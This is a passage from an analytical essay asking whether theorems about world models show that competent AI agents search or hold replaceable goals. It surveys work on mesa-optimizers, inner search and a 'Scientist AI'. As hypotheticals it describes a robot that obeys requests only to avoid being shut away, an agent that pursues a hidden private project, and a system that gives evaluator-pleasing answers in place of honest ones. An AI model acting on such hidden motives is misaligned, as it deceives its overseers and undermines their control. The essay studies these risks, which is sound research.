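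*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the training criterion, an instruction given in deployment, and an objective that describes what the deployed system does. It adds that training a system with reward does not establish that the system maximizes that reward in deployment.

The 2025 theorem and Cifuentes's extension of it to randomized agents are about instructions given to the agent. The 2024 theorem uses the kind of utility function an observer would fit to an agent's behavior, but Richens and Everitt stipulate the function and assume that the agent comes close to maximizing it. Conant and Ashby stipulate even less, since their regulator only has to make the outcome predictable. None of these theorems refers to an objective inside the agent, and a proof cannot do so if its only evidence about the agent is the agent's policy.

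Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical about goals. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they examine a behavioural measure that scores a system by how well one can predict its actions by assuming it optimizes for a given goal. A mouse that heads steadily for the cheese in a maze scores high. They object that if there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing it as any other. They also ask how one would distinguish wanting to win a tennis match from wanting to win it by a certain margin. Looking inside the system doesn't obviously help, because someone must decide what counts as a goal before a classifier can be trained to detect goals in a network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure. Even if that conclusion is too strong, a system can have a goal in one of the three senses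 without having it in another, so evidence for a goal in one sense is not automatically evidence for a goal in another.

### Fitting a goal to anything

Some theorems do derive a utility function from behaviour. The best known, by the statistician Leonard Savage, shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, the agent behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function according to a set of beliefs. Such results, called *representation theorems*, seem to offer what the 2025 theorem lacks, since they derive both the beliefs and the goal.

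Richens and colleagues explain that they did not take this route because one may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that picks every action at random, and such a policy requires no knowledge of the world. Suppose the fetching robot presses, knocks or turns away with equal probability whenever it meets a door. Its behavior is consistent with not caring what happens, but also with wanting the door open and believing that nothing it does can make any difference. Neither description shows what the robot has learned about doors.

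A reward fitted to an agent's behaviour can also just restate its policy. Rawat and Rust describe a trivial estimator that sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses it. In the standard model of noisy choice, this reward reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly, whatever that behaviour is.

Savage's theorem also requires the agent's ranking of all the available actions, while a policy shows only the top-ranked one. It also assumes axioms that, according to Richens and colleagues, most current AI systems do not satisfy. They instead assume that the agent is competent, and they derive facts about the real environment rather than the beliefs that would explain the agent's behavior. Their variant for recovering an agent's own beliefs is closer to Savage's theorem, but it too starts from a known list of goals.

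### How much an optimal policy tells us

Harwood and colleagues calculate how much an optimal policy reveals about the environment when the agent has a single reward function that depends only on the state. An observer who starts out ignorant of the environment learns exactly n log₂ m bits about it from being told the policy, where n is the number of states (not the depth of a goal, as in the 2025 theorem) and m is the number of actions. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. That is a small part of a full world model, because specifying its 2,000 transition probabilities exactly would take infinitely many bits.

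The reward function doesn't appear in the formula, and the answer is the same for every non-constant reward function and for the usual ways of adding up reward over time. This follows from a symmetry. A deterministic policy without memory picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ such policies. If one policy is optimal in some environment, swapping the effects of the actions gives an equally likely environment in which a different policy is optimal. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties are too rare to affect the calculation. Learning which policy is optimal narrows the possible environments to one part in mⁿ, which is n log m bits of information.

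The observer in this calculation already knows the reward. An example that is not from the paper shows how much this knowledge matters. A robot moves between a north room and a south room, each with a red and a green button. In each room, one button puts the robot in the north room nine times in ten, and the other puts it in the south room nine times in ten. The observer doesn't know which colour does which in either room, and considers all four arrangements equally likely. The robot earns a reward for every step it spends in one of the rooms, and each room is equally likely to be the rewarded one. The optimal policies are as follows.

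| Usual effect of the red button | Best policy if north is rewarded | Best policy if south is rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Leads north from both rooms | red in both rooms | green in both rooms |
| Leads south from both rooms | green in both rooms | red in both rooms |
| Keeps the robot where it is | red in north, green in south | green in north, red in south |
| Moves it to the other room | green in north, red in south | red in north, green in south |

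Suppose the observer learns that the robot always presses red. If the observer knows that north is the rewarded room, only the top row fits, so the policy narrows four arrangements to one. That is 2 bits, which matches the formula for two states and two actions. If the observer doesn't know which room is rewarded, the top two rows both fit, and the policy gives only 1 bit about the environment. The observer knows that red leads to the same room wherever the robot starts, but not which room.

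The policy gives the observer 0 bits of information about the goal. Always pressing red is the best policy in one arrangement if north is rewarded and in one arrangement if south is, so the odds are still even. If the observer then learns what the buttons do, the same policy provides 1 bit by showing which room is rewarded.

The zero holds beyond the two-room case. Under Harwood and colleagues' conditions, every policy is equally likely to be optimal whatever the reward is, so seeing the policy cannot make one reward more probable than another, provided that the observer sees no connection between the reward and the environment. The result covers only policies that are exactly optimal, deterministic and memoryless. It also requires that the observer have no idea which action does what. Harwood and colleagues start from a uniform distribution over environments and extend the proof to any distribution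 that stays the same when the actions are relabelled. People can often guess what a robot is after because they know much more about its environment than this observer does.

### An agent that takes requests

A defender of the inference from world models to goals can reply that having the goal as an input is not a weakness. An agent that meets the 2025 condition does nearly as well as possible on each goal it is given. Changing that one input redirects the agent without making it less competent, which is what "retargetable" means. Any agent that the theorem covers therefore already has a replaceable goal.

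This is correct, but the theorem assumes retargetability. It shows that an agent which is retargetable in this way must carry a world model, and the converse doesn't follow. The other theorems cover agents that need not be retargetable. The office robot of the 2024 theorem carries a whole causal model and has one fixed objective, and the robot with the two buttons carries information about its environment but has no input for requests.

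The premise also concerns obeying instructions, which an agent could do from more than one motive. One fetching robot might deliver the mug because the objective it represents internally is to fulfil requests. Another might represent only the objective of staying in service, and deliver the mug because robots that ignore requests are put in storage. As long as fulfilling each request is the best way to stay in service, the two robots have the same policy, and the procedure of Richens and colleagues recovers the same transition probabilities from both. A new request changes the second robot's behaviour but not its ultimate objective, because the robot treats the request as another fact about its situation.

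Whether such an agent has many goals or one depends partly on how we describe it. If we treat the current request as part of the state, like the position of the mug, then the agent has an ordinary policy with a single fixed reward for satisfying whatever the current request is. The agent's behaviour fits both descriptions equally well.

The premise excludes some ulterior motives but leaves room for others. It covers every goal up to a certain depth, and some of those goals would presumably frustrate a private aim. A robot bent on keeping its battery full, for example, would fail when asked to run the battery down. But the condition concerns only the probability that the robot eventually satisfies the request, so a robot that fulfils every request and then spends the rest of its time on its own project has a failure rate of zero. When a request has no deadline, the robot can even work on the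 project first, as long as this doesn't spoil the request. Its aim could also concern something outside the modelled environment, such as what the engineers think of it.

The condition depends on both ability and willingness. An agent could know everything about the doors but fail most requests because it took no interest in them, and the theorem would then not apply to it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can have a world model and still violate their condition, though their example is an error in planning.

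Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result for agents that answer questions. Two of the co-authors, Richens and Everitt, also wrote the 2024 theorem. In one example, a system reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather, including some whose answers its developers cannot check, such as whether the sun was shining. An honest system would report its own best guess, while another might give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Both take a question as input and answer competently, and both get full marks if the developers' judgements are always correct during training. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee the honest system. Asking either system a different question changes its answer but not what it aims at in answering.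 Whether researchers can find and change that aim inside a network is a question for experiments.

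## Must an agent that contains a model search with it?

An agent that contains a model need not search with it. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, "not its specific use". The agent might consult the model whenever it acts, or the model might be recoverable only because whatever shaped the agent's habits had to take account of how the world works.

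### A robot that reads from a card

In the ten-push requests, where a push opens the stockroom door three times in ten, the robot's best first step is to the right if k is 0, 1 or 2 and to the left if k is anything from 3 to 9. Suppose an engineer prints these ten answers on a card and builds a robot that looks up k, takes the step on the card and then keeps pushing the door. The extraction procedure works on this robot, finding the switch at k = 3 and returning 0.3. The robot therefore contains a model in the theorem's sense, but it does no planning, because it never estimates how often the door opens or compares two routes.

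In principle, a lookup table could satisfy the whole theorem, not just handle ten requests. There are finitely many goals up to any given depth, and finitely many combinations of state and progress towards each goal, so the table could list the best action for every case. It would be extremely long, but its failure rate would be zero.

With a single fixed reward, the table for 20 states and 5 actions takes about 46 bits to write down. By the formula of Harwood and colleagues, an optimal policy conveys the same amount of information about its environment. So the table consists entirely of information about the environment and does no planning.

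An engineer who knew the figure of 0.3 could have filled in the card by calculating both routes' chances of success for each k and printing the better one. This is a search that uses a model, but the engineer does it before the robot moves. The engineer could also have used trial and error, sending a robot down each route a hundred times for each k and printing whichever route succeeded more often. This would almost always pick the right route, even at k = 2, where the chances are closest, at 62% and 38%. The finished card would encode the door's probability even though nobody had estimated it. Training by reward can work in much the same way, because it makes successful actions more likely without necessarily leaving behind anything that compares actions.

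A defender of the inference could widen it to include the table's history, and say that anything that behaves like an agent either contains a search or came from a process that included one. That may well be true, but training is already such a search, and its objective is the one the programmers wrote. The wider claim therefore gives no reason to think that a trained network runs a search of its own or has its own objective.

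The difference between the card and a planner matters when the environment changes. Suppose someone oils the door, and it now opens nine times in ten. A robot that computes its choices from a stored estimate has to update one number, which switches six of its ten answers (for k = 3 to 8) from left to right. For the robot with the card, an engineer has to reprint those six rows.

This suggests testing whether an agent consults a model by changing the stored estimate and checking whether the agent's choices change to match. Interpretability researchers run tests of this kind on the internal activity of networks. Richens and colleagues can't run them with their procedure because it uses only the agent's choices, which is also why it works on systems whose internals are secret. They warn that the interpretability test risks circularity, since assuming that an agent responds consistently to such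 edits is close to assuming that it has a causal model. Circularity is much less of a concern if researchers make the edit and observe the response instead of assuming it.

Even an agent that passes the test may not be searching. The robot could multiply its estimate by the number of pushes, round to the nearest whole number, and step left if k is at least that large. This rule gives the best first step, or one nearly as good, for any number of pushes. Changing the estimate from 0.3 to 0.9 also changes the robot's choices in the right way, so the robot does use a model. But it only multiplies, rounds and compares. Like Demski's missile, which steers by formula, it doesn't generate candidate plans or predict their outcomes.

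### What a limit on program length rules out

Two programs can behave identically but work differently. *Behavior versus structure* gives the example of quicksort and bubble sort, which return the same sorted list by different procedures. The necessity results cannot be used to distinguish such programs, because their premises are only about inputs and outputs.

Savage's theorem also doesn't show that an agent computes a utility function, because the agent may never compute the one that fits its preferences. The 2024 theorem doesn't show that an agent's decisions depend on an internal copy of the causal model. Conclusions like these about an agent's parts require a premise about those parts.

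The simplest such premise limits the length of the agent's program. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair notes that a table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. A short program that performs well for long enough therefore cannot be a table. The limit can't be too strict, though, or it would exclude every competent program, including the planner.

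*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) calculates how short a program must be to rule out a lookup table. It defines a lookup table as a program that stores a code for each input and output and searches for the matching row. The codes can be much shorter than the strings they stand for, but they must be distinguishable, and the most compact scheme gives the shortest codes to the most common entries. A table with N entries, all different, needs at least N log₂ N bits. For a hundred inputs and a hundred outputs (N = 200), this is about 1,530 bits, plus whatever the program needs for encoding and searching. A robot's table can be smaller because its outputs repeat. If the robot has five actions and uses them equally often, the same method shows that a million-bit program that picks the right action in 51,000 different situations cannot be a table of this kind.

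This bound depends on the definition. A commenter on the post asked about programs that hash the input to get a row number, which don't need to store the inputs. The commenter suggested counting distinct outputs instead, and the post's author agreed that this is the relevant number for excluding tables from every part of a program. That count excludes almost nothing for a robot with only five possible actions.

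Another commenter argued that almost all real programs mix tables with calculation, and that knowing which algorithm a program runs matters more than knowing whether it is a table. This is a serious problem for the inference to search, because planning is not the only alternative to a table. The multiply-and-round rule is far shorter than a table that covers many different numbers of pushes, and simpler than a program that calculates the binomial chances of both routes. Altair gives another example, in which a robot in a maze without loops always reaches the end by staying against the left wall, however large the maze is. A length limit favours search only where no equally short rule does as well, which depends on the tasks.

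We can also turn the length argument into a claim about probability. Suppose we write a planner as a program, and then find a policy that behaves like the planner and is only slightly longer. Very few programs of that length behave like the planner, but we can conclude that the policy is probably the planner with small modifications only if we show that no quite different program of similar length behaves the same way. The multiply-and-round rule shows that such programs can exist.

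*robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* does prove something about structure, but from a different premise. In a fixed, finite environment, no level of performance implies any structure, because a large enough table can match it. The post therefore considers an environment that keeps growing, such as an office building that keeps adding floors, and a policy that runs on a machine with finitely many internal states. A table eventually runs out of rows and falls back on a single default action. If a policy's success grows faster than any default action would allow, it must take at least two different actions on infinitely many inputs each. A finite machine can do this only if its transitions contain at least two loops. However, a machine that turns left whenever its input ends in 0 and right whenever it ends in 1 also has two loops, and the post acknowledges that this structure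 is far from enough to call a policy an agent.

### Whose model is it?

A weak definition of "model" makes it easier to prove that every competent system has one. Thobani uses a bicycle to make this objection to the internal model principle. As the front wheel rolls over bumpy ground, each terrain height gives the suspension spring a different length. If the terrain changes according to a fixed rule, the spring meets the principle's criteria for a model of it. But the ground simply pushes on the spring, which doesn't use this correspondence to predict anything. Nor can anyone lift the bicycle off the ground and use the spring to find out what the next stretch of terrain is like.

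One could strengthen the criteria by requiring a controller to keep tracking the world after contact ends. Thobani responds with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, and a low one drags it to the seabed. If radioactive decay inside the rock serves as a clock, the rock's location and the clock together are enough to work out the height of every later wave. Someone could therefore sort the rock's states into two groups that always match the waves, but the only obvious way to do so is to know the waves already.

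Thobani concludes that a genuine model must yield predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. The 2025 theorem does better than the rock at yielding predictions, because Richens and colleagues use the same extraction procedure for every agent and environment the theorem covers, and whoever runs it doesn't need to know the transition probabilities in advance. So the card with ten answers does support real predictions about the door, but the person running the procedure makes them, and the robot has no way to use them.

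Virgo and colleagues accept that a model can depend on an observer, and they prove a good regulator theorem on that basis. The observer first chooses a *good set*, the combined states of agent and environment that count as success, and then picks a *regulating set* within it that the system never leaves once inside. The observer can then attribute to each internal state of the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states that accompany it in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs update consistently. Each time the agent acts and gets a sensor reading, its new belief includes every possibility that the action and the reading leave open.

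An example that is not from the paper shows how little internal state this requires. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when its heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater off at 22°C and on at 20°C. An observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is at 20 or 21 degrees while the heater is on, and at 21 or 22 while it is off. If the heater is on and the next reading is 22, the heater turns off, and the new belief, "21 or 22", includes the actual temperature. The beliefs stay consistent forever, although the thermostat's only internal state is a single switch.

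Virgo and colleagues give an even simpler example, a doorstop, which has only one internal state and is therefore assigned one unchanging belief. They call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change with each clue and reflect real knowledge of the case. In general, they write, the model belongs "as much to the observer as it does to the system itself". They add that the choice of interpretation isn't arbitrary, because it depends on real patterns in the system's dynamics.

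So the model in their theorem is part of an interpretation that the agent's dynamics permit. The observer has to supply the rules of the environment, whereas the 2025 procedure recovers them from the agent's choices. The observer also supplies the goal, as the good set, so the interpretation can't be evidence that the agent has that goal.

### A model that the agent has to use

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* comes closer to showing that an agent must use a model. It assumes a regulator that receives information in two rounds. After the first, the regulator can keep only a summary, which must be as small as possible. In the second, it learns which "game" it is playing, meaning which choices it has and what they are worth in each state of the world. It must then act on the summary and the game alone.

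Suppose the fetching robot spends the morning looking for signs that the blue mug is in the kitchen, and learns the rewards for going and staying only in the afternoon. Going to the kitchen earns one point if the mug is there and nothing otherwise. Staying earns a guaranteed fraction of a point. The robot should go when the probability that the mug is in the kitchen is greater than that fraction. In the morning it sees one of three signs. A coffee ring on the counter or an empty hook in the cupboard makes the probability 0.6, and a glimpse of something blue makes it 0.9.

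If the payment is always 0.5, the robot should go no matter which sign it saw, so it doesn't need to remember anything. If the payment might also be 0.8, the robot should turn down 0.8 only after the glimpse, so its summary must distinguish the glimpse from the other two signs. The summary doesn't need to distinguish the coffee ring from the empty hook, because the robot should make the same choice after either one in every game, and separate summaries would waste memory. The robot ends up with one summary for each probability.

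The general proof uses the same reasoning. If two first-round observations imply the same probabilities for the state of the world, the same action is optimal after either one in every game, so the smallest possible summary merges them. If they imply different probabilities, a rich enough range of games includes one in which the optimal actions differ, so an optimal regulator must summarize them differently. The summaries therefore correspond one to one with the probability distributions that first-round observations can imply.

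Unlike the robot with the card, this regulator cannot ignore its model, because the morning's evidence can affect the afternoon's action only through the summary. But using the model doesn't require search. The example has two summaries and two payments, and the robot can follow a fixed rule: go to the kitchen unless the summary stands for 0.6 and the payment is 0.8.

The summary doesn't contain a goal either. The payoffs come with the game, and the proof assumes that the regulator maximizes them. The proof shows that neural networks meeting its conditions use a model, but maximization is one of those conditions. It therefore only partly supports one commenter's reading of the post, that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use models for something resembling expected utility maximization. Wentworth remarks that a bottleneck can force the use of a mesa-optimizer in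 much the same way, but the proof doesn't cover that claim.

The summary also differs from a world model as Richens and colleagues define it. It gives the probability that the mug is in the kitchen, but not what would happen if the robot pushed a door, unless the unknown state includes how the door works. The conditions are also strict, because the regulator must be exactly optimal and store nothing unnecessary. Nayebi's theorem about memory doesn't require exact optimality, but its conclusion is correspondingly weaker.

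### The agent-like structure problem

The theorem Wentworth hopes for in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* would justify the inference to search, but it doesn't exist yet. It would show that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world contains a world model and a search process with probability approaching 1 as the system gets larger or optimizes harder.

Wentworth means separate parts with narrow interfaces. The world model takes in observations and answers queries, while the search process takes in a goal and returns a plan. Apart from random noise, no other information passes between these parts and the rest of the system. The search doesn't have to go through actions one by one. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof of such a theorem, or for a disproof along with a proof of a weaker version.

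The 2025 theorem would fail Wentworth's requirements because it establishes only a fact about behaviour and assumes that the agent can see the full state of the environment, an assumption Wentworth considers too unrealistic for a solution. Altair hopes for a formula that gives the minimum amount of agent structure a policy must have, based on its length, running time and performance. He allows that this minimum might be zero, because a whole class of policies might perform perfectly in the long run without any such structure.

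Alex Flint offered a counterexample in a comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. Flint starts with an agent that keeps its world model and its planning separate and uses some form of gradient descent for both, then constructs a second agent that reaches the same plan without the separation. The second agent starts with a rough plan and samples several candidate world models. It scores each model on the modelling objective, for example by how well it fits past observations, and adjusts the plan slightly to do better in each model, with larger adjustments for models that score higher. It then repeats the process with new samples.

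For the fetching robot, one sampled model might have the stockroom door opening one time in ten, and another three times in ten. If the second fits the robot's experience better, it has more influence on the route. After enough rounds, the robot should settle on the same route as one that first estimates the probability that the door opens and then plans. But it never stores an overall estimate of that probability. Flint adds that someone with only the machine code might find it very difficult to tell the model from the planning.

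This is a good argument against expecting a separate world model, but not against expecting search, because Flint's agent spends all its time evaluating and improving a plan. The robot with the card, by contrast, never searches, even though one can recover a model from it. Flint's agent also generally needs more computation than the one it replaces, and Flint noted that it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version must separate modelling from planning. Wentworth holds that a proof may use any one realistic way of making the problem precise, but a disproof has to work for all of them.

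In the same discussion, Flint described a computer that sends out simple robots every day and bases each new batch on the previous day's best performers. None of these robots plans, and if the whole system has a world model, it is spread across the computer, the robots and their surroundings. The robots improve very slowly this way, so engineers could speed up the process by using the robots' video recordings to train a predictor of how well any given policy would do, then searching for policies with high predicted performance. The system would now have an obvious world model and search process. The engineers would be adding both to save time, and none of the necessity theorems limits how much time or computation an agent may use.

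## Do the theorems make search or a replaceable goal more likely?

The necessity theorems don't prove that a competent agent searches. A proof that an agent has a model also isn't evidence that the agent is a planner, even though planners need models. A small calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows why.

Suppose an engineer has never heard of the 2025 theorem but knows that the fetching robot meets its condition. The engineer considers three kinds of policy. A planner predicts the results of several plans and picks one. In a compiled policy, training has already fixed the response to each situation, so the policy never compares plans, but one can still recover a model from its choices. The third kind has no model.

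| Kind of policy | Engineer's initial credence | If the theorem eliminated the third kind | If the theorem relabels the third kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.2 |
| Compiled policy with an implicit model | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| Policy with no model | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem doesn't eliminate any machines, so the planner stays at 0.2. For the third kind, the engineer was probably thinking of something like the robot that reads its answers from a card, and the theorem shows that a sufficiently competent robot of this sort contains a model too. That robot is as likely as before, and the engineer only has to move it to the second row. If the theorem did eliminate the third kind, the engineer would have to scale up the other two credences to sum to 1, which would raise the planner to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

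Part of the 0.3 might have been assigned to machines that cannot exist, such as a robot that wins its bets on the door even though its choices carry no information about how often the door opens. If those machines had half of the 0.3, removing their share and scaling up the remaining probabilities gives the planner about 0.24.

The robot's competence could be better evidence that it plans than the theorem is. Suppose the engineer starts with the same credences before learning how well the robot performs, and thinks that 60% of planners and 30% of other policies meet the theorem's condition. Learning that the robot meets it then raises her credence that the robot is a planner from 0.2 to 0.33. These percentages are beliefs about what training produces, which the theorem doesn't address. Most arguments for expecting search are attempts to justify such beliefs.

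### A model that is already paid for

One argument is that learning a model is the hard part of planning. Every sufficiently competent agent has to learn one anyway, and a planner that uses it requires few additional resources and helps with every task. The benefit could be large, since the same model can serve any objective.

*Convergence Towards World-Models*, an essay by Thane Ruthenis, describes how this might happen during training. A system starts with heuristics that link observations directly to actions. As its world-model grows, it can develop heuristics that respond to what the model implies. Such a heuristic might always give the same output, consult a lookup table, or run a "planning loop", which searches the model for actions that would bring about a certain condition. If several heuristics need a planning loop, sharing one saves memory.

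A planner needs a model it can use to predict what would happen after a push. The theorem guarantees only that someone could work out the answer from the agent's choices, so it doesn't show that the agent already has such a model. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, recovering all 2,000 probabilities with 25-push requests could take 50,000 requests. If a network's model existed only in this sense, adding a planner would take a lot of computation.

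Even an explicit world model doesn't establish that an agent searches or has a replaceable goal. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes some methods that use a model to optimize actions at decision time and others that use it during training to produce a reactive policy, which needn't plan. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) treats the model and the planner as separate roles. The model describes how the world changes, while the planner chooses actions according to an objective, and engineers can use different planners with the same model.

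It is plausible that a network with many tasks would store its predictions in a reusable form, since one set of predictions would serve every task. But this argument relies on the variety of the tasks and the limits on memory, rather than on the theorem, which shows only that the information is present.

A shared planner also wouldn't necessarily give the agent a single goal. Ruthenis suggests that each heuristic might call the planner with its own target, so the system would pursue a mixture of targets, possibly inconsistently. Some of these could be proxies for reward that the system discovered early. If heading for the front desk already earns the fetching robot 98% of the available reward, a later heuristic for finding the requester can add at most the remaining 2%, and may never displace the older one. Replacing the goal of such a system would mean replacing many targets.

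The theorem might also affect what engineers build. Richens and colleagues argue that it removes a key motivation for "model-free" methods, which are designed to avoid learning a model, and favours architectures with explicit models. If engineers take this advice, more agents may be planners. But engineers would have designed those planners and their goal inputs, so such agents would not be evidence that training produces planners on its own. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building search into a system could even make it less useful for the system to learn another search internally.

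### Search as a short description of many behaviours

Hubinger and colleagues offer a different reason to expect search, which is that a search program can be much shorter than a list of the actions it would choose. They assume that some tasks need a complex policy and that training is biased towards simple networks. Their example is a network that must output a path through a given maze. For illustration, memorizing a route with 1,000 left-or-right turns takes 1,000 bits. If a general route-finder that can solve any maze takes only 600 bits, a training process that strongly favours short programs might produce it even if there was only one maze in training.

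The route-finder is short partly because it receives the maze as an input and doesn't have to store a map. An agent that meets the condition of the 2025 theorem has to carry information about its environment. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a compiled optimal policy for one fixed reward takes about 46 bits, far less than a full model. The model has 1,900 independent probabilities, which take 13,300 bits at 7 bits each, before adding any code for planning. If the agent needed a separate 46-bit table for each of many unrelated rewards, the model would take less space than the tables after about 290 rewards.

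The compression argument depends on the variety of the tasks. The theorem also assumes competence on many goals, but the compression argument doesn't use the theorem's conclusion, so the theorem doesn't make the argument any stronger.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the effect of variety with a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, and each kind needs a completely different policy. It costs f(x) bits to produce a network that can do x bits of optimization for itself in whatever situation it meets. Training spreads the remaining bits evenly over the N situations, so each situation receives a total of

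(P − f(x))/N + x.

The model assumes that training finds the x that maximizes this total. Suppose P is 1,000,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is 5, out of a total of about 100,000 bits, so training supplies almost all of the bits. With 1,000 kinds, the best x is 500 out of a total of 1,250, so the network itself supplies 40% of the bits.

The assumption that each situation needs a completely different policy is very strong. Two floors of an office building have similar doors, so what the robot learns on one floor helps on the other, and the robot faces fewer separate situations than it seems to. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model relies on many questionable simplifications.

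*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* raises a deeper objection, which is that the compression argument wrongly measures simplicity by a program's length, which doesn't determine how long the program takes to run. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, which takes 3.6 million shuffles on average for a list of ten different items. Programmers like short programs because they save programmers' time. But a neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, and any it uses to compare plans can't go toward a better direct response. The essay gives AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, as an example of a very strong player that probably doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts.

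Hubinger and colleagues accept part of this. They expect a penalty on running time to discourage search, and they conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. They also raise the problem of *reachability*. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, but a search procedure may be useless until most of its parts are in place, so there may be no path of steady improvement that leads to it. Evolution produced brains that search, but it was under pressure to compress, because it selects DNA, which has to describe a whole brain compactly. Gradient descent lacks this pressure because it adjusts each of a network's parameters directly.

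However, Hubinger and colleagues note that networks able to save intermediate results have more time to compute, which makes search more feasible. The balance between compression and running time therefore varies with the architecture and the task.

### One search with a slot for the goal

John Wentworth thinks the objection about running time assumes a crude kind of search. In the comments on Wentworth's essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah argues that a network limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten or a million, but then most of its skill would lie in choosing which plans to consider. Wentworth replies that efficient search methods can generate their own shortcuts. For example, the fetching robot can choose which corridor to try first by ignoring the walls and using the straight-line distance to its destination. This shortcut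 works for almost any destination in the building, so it depends much more on the environment than on the goal.

Wentworth also gives a reason to expect a replaceable goal. Planning usually involves solving smaller problems. To fetch a mug from the third floor, the robot has to get to the lift, then to the kitchen, then back to the requester. A single routine that accepts any destination can solve all three problems, and takes up less space than three separate routines. If tasks are varied and training favours compact networks, we should expect one general-purpose search with an input for the goal. Wentworth proposes aligning a trained network by finding this search and connecting its goal input to the network's own representation of what we want. This would eliminate the inner alignment problem, though someone would still have to choose the right target.

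The theorem gives this argument a little support. The model it recovers covers every transition and doesn't favour any particular goal, so the agent carries information useful for pursuing other goals. But an efficient planner also needs to know which plans are worth considering, and that knowledge may be specific to one goal. A commenter gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. Suppose we replaced its goal with maximizing the largest number of pawns it ever has. Its model of the rules would still be perfect and its search would still run, but it would lose much of its competence because its endgame tables and its methods for judging positions are designed for winning.

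Wentworth largely accepts the point about specialized programs, but replies that general systems will pose most of the extreme risk and that such systems can't rely on methods that work for only one goal. That reply is reasonable, but it restricts the argument to systems that are already very general. The commenter responds that even general systems will be much better at some tasks than others, so a new goal could put them at a serious disadvantage.

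Shah also asks what gives the search its goal. If the search is a subroutine, some other part of the network decides which problems to give it, and replacing a single subgoal would leave that part unchanged. Wentworth proposes replacing the goal only in the outermost call, which sets the overall problem. Shah concedes that a trained network could plausibly have this architecture, but still expects search to play a smaller role and networks to be more specialized. In the fetching robot, the outermost call might contain only the current request. The robot would then have a real search with a replaceable goal, but that would not be evidence that it has an aim of its own.

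Some of the disagreement is about the word "search". *Searching for Search* remarks that trying to describe the general class of computation makes it clear that we don't know what search is. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* treats a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, while Wentworth's definition doesn't depend on that number. People using these two definitions could therefore agree about everything a network computes and still disagree about whether it searches.

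### Can training for prediction alone produce an optimizer?

Even if a world model doesn't imply a planner, Ruthenis doubts that training a network only to predict is a safe way to avoid goals. Suppose engineers show a network the first half of a surveillance video and train it to predict the second half. They can reward it only for accurate predictions, not for having a good world model. A detailed model of the scene takes a lot of space, whereas an optimizer that works out the details when it needs them might be much simpler. Many possible optimizers, with different goals, would also predict well because doing so served their goals, but there is only about one correct model. A bias towards simplicity could therefore favour one of the optimizers.

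Ruthenis presents this as plausible rather than established, and lists several difficulties. Training would have to start by building part of the model, because gradient descent can't jump straight to an optimizer. The optimizer would see only one video at a time, while training draws on all of them. Working out a model before using it is also slower than having one ready, so a penalty on running time would count against the optimizer.

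*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that favoring simplicity makes hidden goals less likely. In it, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose "Scientist AI", a system that explains data and answers questions but has no goals of its own. It would weigh theories by their length as well as their fit to the data. Each additional bit would halve a theory's initial probability, so ten bits of hidden "agentic instructions" would divide it by 1,024. An agentic theory would also be at a disadvantage because any computation used for scheming would be unavailable for prediction.

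Bengio and colleagues compare a model with the same model plus an agent, which is longer, whereas Ruthenis compares a stored model with an agent that can reconstruct the model, which may be shorter. Whether it is shorter depends on how much of the model the agent can reconstruct by reasoning. Reasoning alone can't reveal that one particular door opens three times in ten, so an optimizer would have to store or observe that fact, just as a plain predictor would. If the fact instead follows from a general rule about doors, a plain predictor can use the rule too. Ruthenis's argument therefore needs a further premise, that a program with goals can reconstruct the details and still be shorter than any program without goals that does the same.

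A network that predicts well has a predictive model by definition, so we don't need the 2025 theorem to show that it has one. That theorem lets us infer a model from success at pursuing goals.

People are especially hard to predict because they plan. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network that can reason about human planning may be able to reuse the same mechanisms to make its own plans. If so, a sufficiently good model of people would already contain most of what a network needs to plan. A network can sometimes predict people accurately without simulating their reasons, for example by learning that they take the lift at five o'clock. But the better it has to predict people in unfamiliar situations, the less likely such regularities are to be enough.

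In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They group possible predictors by their training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The probability is then at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, it would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

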